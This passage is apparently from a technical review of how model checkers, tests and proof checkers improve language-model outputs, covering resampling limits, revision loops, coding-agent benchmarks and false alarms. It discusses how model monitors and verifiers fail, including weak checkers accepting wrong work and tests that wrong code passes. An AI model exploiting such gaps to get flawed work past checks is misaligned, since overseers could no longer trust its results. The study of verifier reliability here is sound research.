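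An ordinary vote gives good and poor checkers equal weight. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used 33 small and medium-sized checkers to choose among answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Weighting the checkers based on their known accuracy beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Calculating these weights required a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. When the team used only 1% of those answers to learn the weights, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

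The Weaver method needs few labels because it estimates each checker's accuracy from how often that checker agrees with the others. It beat plain averaging by 17.1% on average.

Kohli, by contrast, found that weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors, even with the correct answers available. The two results are compatible because Saad-Falcon and colleagues' checkers differed in success rate by up to 37.5 points, so weighting could discount the poor ones, whereas Kohli's nine judges were all about equally accurate. Weaver also assumes that checkers make their mistakes independently. Two checkers that miss the same errors will often agree, and the method may treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

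## How much does a model check improve the final result?

A model's check improves the final result only if a person or system acts on the verdict. A system can discard rejected outputs and generate new ones, ask the generator to revise them, or pass them to a person or a test. The same checker can help in one of these roles and do harm in another, because a false alarm may only waste time or may lead the system to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

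### Discarding rejected outputs and trying again

In resampling, the generator keeps producing outputs until the checker accepts one. Suppose 80% of a generator's outputs are correct, and a weak checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 72 correct ones and 17 wrong ones, so resampling raises the share of correct results from 80% to 80.9%.

The verifier gain, which is this figure minus the generator's own accuracy, is only 0.9 percentage points.

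Unlimited retries can't beat this limit. Each attempt is a new draw from the same mix of correct and wrong outputs, so an accepted output has the same 80.9% chance of being correct whether it came from the first attempt or the fiftieth. Retries only make it less likely that the system ends up with nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts, which produces these results for the weak checker:

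| | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Check, one attempt | 72.0% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| Check, up to two attempts | 79.9% | 18.9% | 1.2% |
| Check, up to three attempts | 80.8% | 19.1% | 0.1% |
| Check, unlimited attempts | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0% |

A better checker raises the limit. The generator produces four correct outputs for every wrong one, and checking multiplies this ratio by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*), where *f* is the false-alarm rate and *c* is the catch rate. For the weak checker, the multiplier is only 1.06. Reaching 95% accuracy, or 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, requires a multiplier of 4.75. A checker that still accepts 90% of correct outputs would have to catch 81% of wrong ones.

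#### Why hard problems fare worse

How much a check can help depends on how often the generator is right, so it can help less on hard problems. Hard problems also need more attempts, which gives a wrong answer more chances to pass the check.

For example, suppose a generator has a 90% chance of solving each easy problem and a 5% chance of solving each hard one, and half of its problems are easy. The checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the generator tries again whenever an answer is rejected. On the first attempt, 90% of accepted answers are correct. Most of the easy problems are then finished, so only 60% of the answers accepted on the second attempt are correct, and 39% on the third. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt isn't worth making even if the compute is free.

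Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this effect with short programming exercises. They accepted programs that passed the exercises' original unit tests, then used a much larger set of tests to determine which were really correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared, even ignoring the computation used. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

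Even with unlimited retries, some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. These models are old and the checks were human-written tests, but the same problem can affect any checker that sometimes accepts wrong work.

Errors from a stronger generator can be harder to catch. Iyengar found that 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. The GPT-4o programs that pass can still be more reliable, because far fewer of its programs are wrong to begin with.

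#### Model judges as filters

Iyengar also used published verdicts by eight model judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers was about 1.8 times as high among accepted answers as among all answers. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted slightly more of both and did not improve the ratio further. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the same mistake. On graduate-level science questions, using nine calls instead of one improved the final result by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

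When an agent gets only one attempt, filtering can reduce the number of correct results. In Iyengar's analysis, one coding agent resolved 32.5% of the bug reports in SWE-Bench Verified without a check. When a model discarded patches that it rated below 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and the agent could not try again. Filtering may still be worthwhile if a wrong patch is much worse than no patch.

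### Asking the generator to revise

False alarms do more harm when the generator revises its answer than when it resamples. Resampling after a false alarm discards a correct answer, but the new attempt is as likely to be right as any other. A generator asked to revise has to look for an error that isn't there, and it may change something that was right.

*Correction and Corruption*, a 2026 paper on error flow, therefore measures revision by two rates, the share of wrong answers that it corrects and the share of correct answers that it corrupts. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong at first, the change in accuracy is

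$$e \times \text{share of wrong answers fixed} - (1-e) \times \text{share of correct answers broken}.$$

Samanta and colleagues measured both rates for Thought-ICS, with each model deciding whether its own answer needed revision. The table shows averages over rounds. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the accuracy below which revision would help.

| Revise if | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Helps if initial accuracy is below |
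|---|---|---|---|
| A single check objects | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine checks objects | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of nine checks object | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine checks object | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

A generator with 80% accuracy would fall to about 72.5% with a single check. Requiring all nine checks to flag an answer before changing it spoils fewer correct answers but also fixes fewer errors, so the break-even point hardly moves. These break-even points are rough because the rates of spoiled and fixed answers both depend on how hard the questions are.

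Further rounds make the problem worse. An answer leaves the loop when the model accepts it, so any correct answers left are ones the model has already misjudged. In later rounds, the models recognised fewer and fewer of them.

How the revision loop ended was a good sign of whether revision had broken correct answers. When the model accepted an answer, revision had broken only 2.5% of the initially correct answers and fixed 6.4% of the initially wrong ones. When the model reported an error but then couldn't find one, revision had broken 51% of the correct answers, and when the loop ran out of rounds, it had broken 77%. Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the first answer in the last two cases, which turned the loss from revision into a small gain in nearly every round.

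The models' main weakness was deciding when to revise, since they could often repair answers that were wrong. Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20–40% when the researchers used the known answers to decide what needed revision.

Other studies of revision disagree about how much it helps. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy mostly levelled off after one or two rounds, and with open-ended answers, later rounds more often turned correct answers into wrong ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports consistent gains for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, although the gains shrank as the rounds continued. The largest gain comes from *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), in which models translated reasoning problems into logic programs. Revising those programs raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. Running a logic program may give the model firmer evidence of an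 error than rereading its own prose would.

### What an accurate verdict is worth to coding agents

In BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta measured how much coding agents gain from a verdict that is always right. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives each request in a new conversation and must work with the code it left after the previous request. It completes the chain if the final code passes every hidden test.

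The ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains of requests. The rate for chains ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. A request failed about twice as often when the code it built on was already broken, so an unnoticed error tended to cause more errors. When the agents' earlier code had passed the hidden tests, they built on it almost as successfully as on the developers' code.

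The researchers then ran the chains again with an outside check. Whenever the hidden tests found an error, the agent received the request again, was told only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. This raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance.

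Repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test by 3–9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, where the agent has to work out what it did earlier before it can fix anything. Although a new conversation helps a model judge its work more fairly, it may make the model worse at repairing that work.

By their own standard, the hidden tests caught every error they could detect and raised no false alarms. A model reviewer that returned only a verdict would probably achieve much less, because the reviewers' verdicts in the same study were barely better than chance.

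#### Saying what is wrong

Telling the model which test failed helped more than telling it only that its answer was rejected. When the original conversation continued, naming the test raised the share of errors that GPT-5.6 repaired in one round from 30% to 46%. In a new conversation, it raised Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate from 17% to 45%. GPT-5.6 needed three or four rejections without the test name to repair as many errors as it did after one message that named the test. Opus still repaired fewer after four.

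An agent that is told only that its work was rejected has to guess what it got wrong, while the name of a failed test hints at which behaviour failed. An explanation from a model reviewer could help in the same way, but only if it identifies the real error. Knowing which test had failed also led Opus to make bolder changes. It broke another test in 12% of repairs, compared with 7% when it didn't know.

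#### The cost of false alarms

Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of false alarms by randomly rejecting some correct submissions from two models on 100 chains of requests. Each chain was a single conversation, and every request in it had to pass after at most one repair.

| Outside check | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| No false alarms | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 10% of correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
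| Rejects 20% | 54% | 58% |
| Rejects 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Rejects 40% | 49% | 53% |
| Rejects 50% | 47% | 53% |

Rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the gain by at most 2 percentage points, while rejecting half of them removed most of it. Each test used 100 chains, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The agents almost always changed their code after a false alarm, but the code still passed the tests about 98% of the time. False alarms did far less damage here than in Thought-ICS. These agents are much stronger, and they could run the code to see whether a change had broken anything.

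False alarms seemed riskier in new conversations. When the check rejected one in ten correct submissions, 4–11% of these false alarms led the model to break a test, across the five models with results. Completion rates changed by anywhere from a 7-point loss to a 4-point gain, and all of these changes could be due to chance.

The strict reviewers in BOBA-Bench rejected about half of the correct implementations, so the last row of the table gives a rough idea of what to expect from them. That row is optimistic because it assumes that the check catches every error, and these reviewers also accepted many wrong implementations. An agent that revised its work on their advice would probably gain little or nothing.

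### Passing flagged work to a person

If a person reviews every flagged output and judges it correctly, false alarms take up the reviewer's time but don't damage correct outputs. The remaining errors are the ones the checker missed.

The weak checker from the resampling example flags 11 of every 100 outputs, and 3 of those are wrong. Fixing them raises accuracy from 80% to 83%. But a person who picked 11 outputs at random would find about two errors, so the checker is only slightly better than random selection at choosing which outputs to review. A checker with an 80% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 24 outputs, 16 of them wrong. Fixing those would raise accuracy to 96%.

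People can also dismiss a valid objection or accept a bad one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of language models in economic theory, treats each objection from a model checker as a lead for a person to investigate. Many objections come from differences in convention or demands for unnecessary generality. The paper warns that people may make mistakes when sorting the objections, but it did not measure those mistakes. It also warns that a claim may pass the check only because the generator and checker make the same error.

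*ProofCouncil* (2026) compares a model critic with human referees on attempts at open mathematical problems. The referees rejected one solution because it relied on a technical claim that its cited sources didn't prove, but the critic accepted it. The critic also kept rejecting another solution that the referees considered correct apart from needing minor revisions. A person who reviewed only the critic's rejections would have caught the second mistake but not the first.

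### Tests, generated checks and proof checkers

Some checks don't depend on a model's judgement once they are running. If a test specifies what a program should return for a certain input, running the program shows whether it does, regardless of any misleading comment or confident explanation.

However, tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover. In one of Stroebl and colleagues' examples, a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

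Even when a test correctly reports a failure, a model may not be able to fix it. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models revised programs after learning how the programs had failed and how many test cases had passed. The models fixed about 35% of the programs that had given wrong answers and 20% of those that had run too slowly.

#### Checking equations as the model writes

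Ordinary software can also check parts of a longer argument. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) extracted equations from a model's reasoning as it wrote them and calculated both sides numerically. If the sides disagreed, the system deleted any text after the equation, inserted a note giving the two values and let the model continue.

On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, this method raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6–7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6–10 percentage points among answers with an equation that failed the check and stayed about the same among the others. The method can't detect a misread problem, a bad strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise, because each equation may be true by itself.

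#### Programs that a model writes to check outputs

A model can also write the checking software. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave a model outputs labelled right or wrong and asked it for short Python functions that would tell them apart. The model then used the functions' mistakes to revise the functions over 20 rounds. The final sets each contained one to six functions, which checked things like an answer's format or whether its parts agreed.

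GPT-4.1 could then run these functions on a draft before giving its final answer. The table shows its accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Task | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| Using software functions (ComplexFuncBench) | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 34.7% | 51.7% |

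The gain was largest for instruction following, probably because code can directly test whether the output follows many kinds of instruction, such as a required format. It is much harder to write a short function that recognises a correct solution to an unfamiliar mathematics problem.

The functions came from labelled answers to the same benchmarks, so they might help less with new tasks. They also still rely partly on a model's judgement, because a model first extracts the information they need, such as the final answer or the steps, and it can make mistakes.

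#### Proof checkers and misread requests

A proof checker such as Lean provides a stronger guarantee, because it accepts a formal proof only if the stated theorem follows. It catches effectively all invalid proofs, so the resampling limit disappears. Stroebl and colleagues name proof checkers as the exception to their argument, because a wrongly rejected proof only requires another attempt.

Yin points out that when a model writes the formal statement of a theorem, the proof checker guarantees that the proof is correct, but not that the statement expresses what the user wanted.

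Suppose a model misreads the request for the interval function and thinks that touching intervals should not count as overlapping. It writes the function with `<` and adds this test:

```python
assert overlaps(9, 10, 10, 11) == False
```

The wrong function passes, and the correct version with `<=` would fail. The model could also state a theorem that the function returns True exactly when both strict comparisons hold, and Lean would accept the proof even though the function violates the request. Writing more tests won't help if they all follow from the same misreading, and revising the code to pass them would turn a correct function into a wrong one. But a person who knows what the request means may spot the mistake more easily in the one-line test than in a long program.

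People who build benchmarks run into the same problem. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a suite of hidden tests for software that coding agents had rebuilt. Of these, 24 made tests reject correct work, and 2 made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. One clue was that three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference program, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a reason to inspect the test, but it doesn't prove the test wrong, because the models could have made the same mistake.
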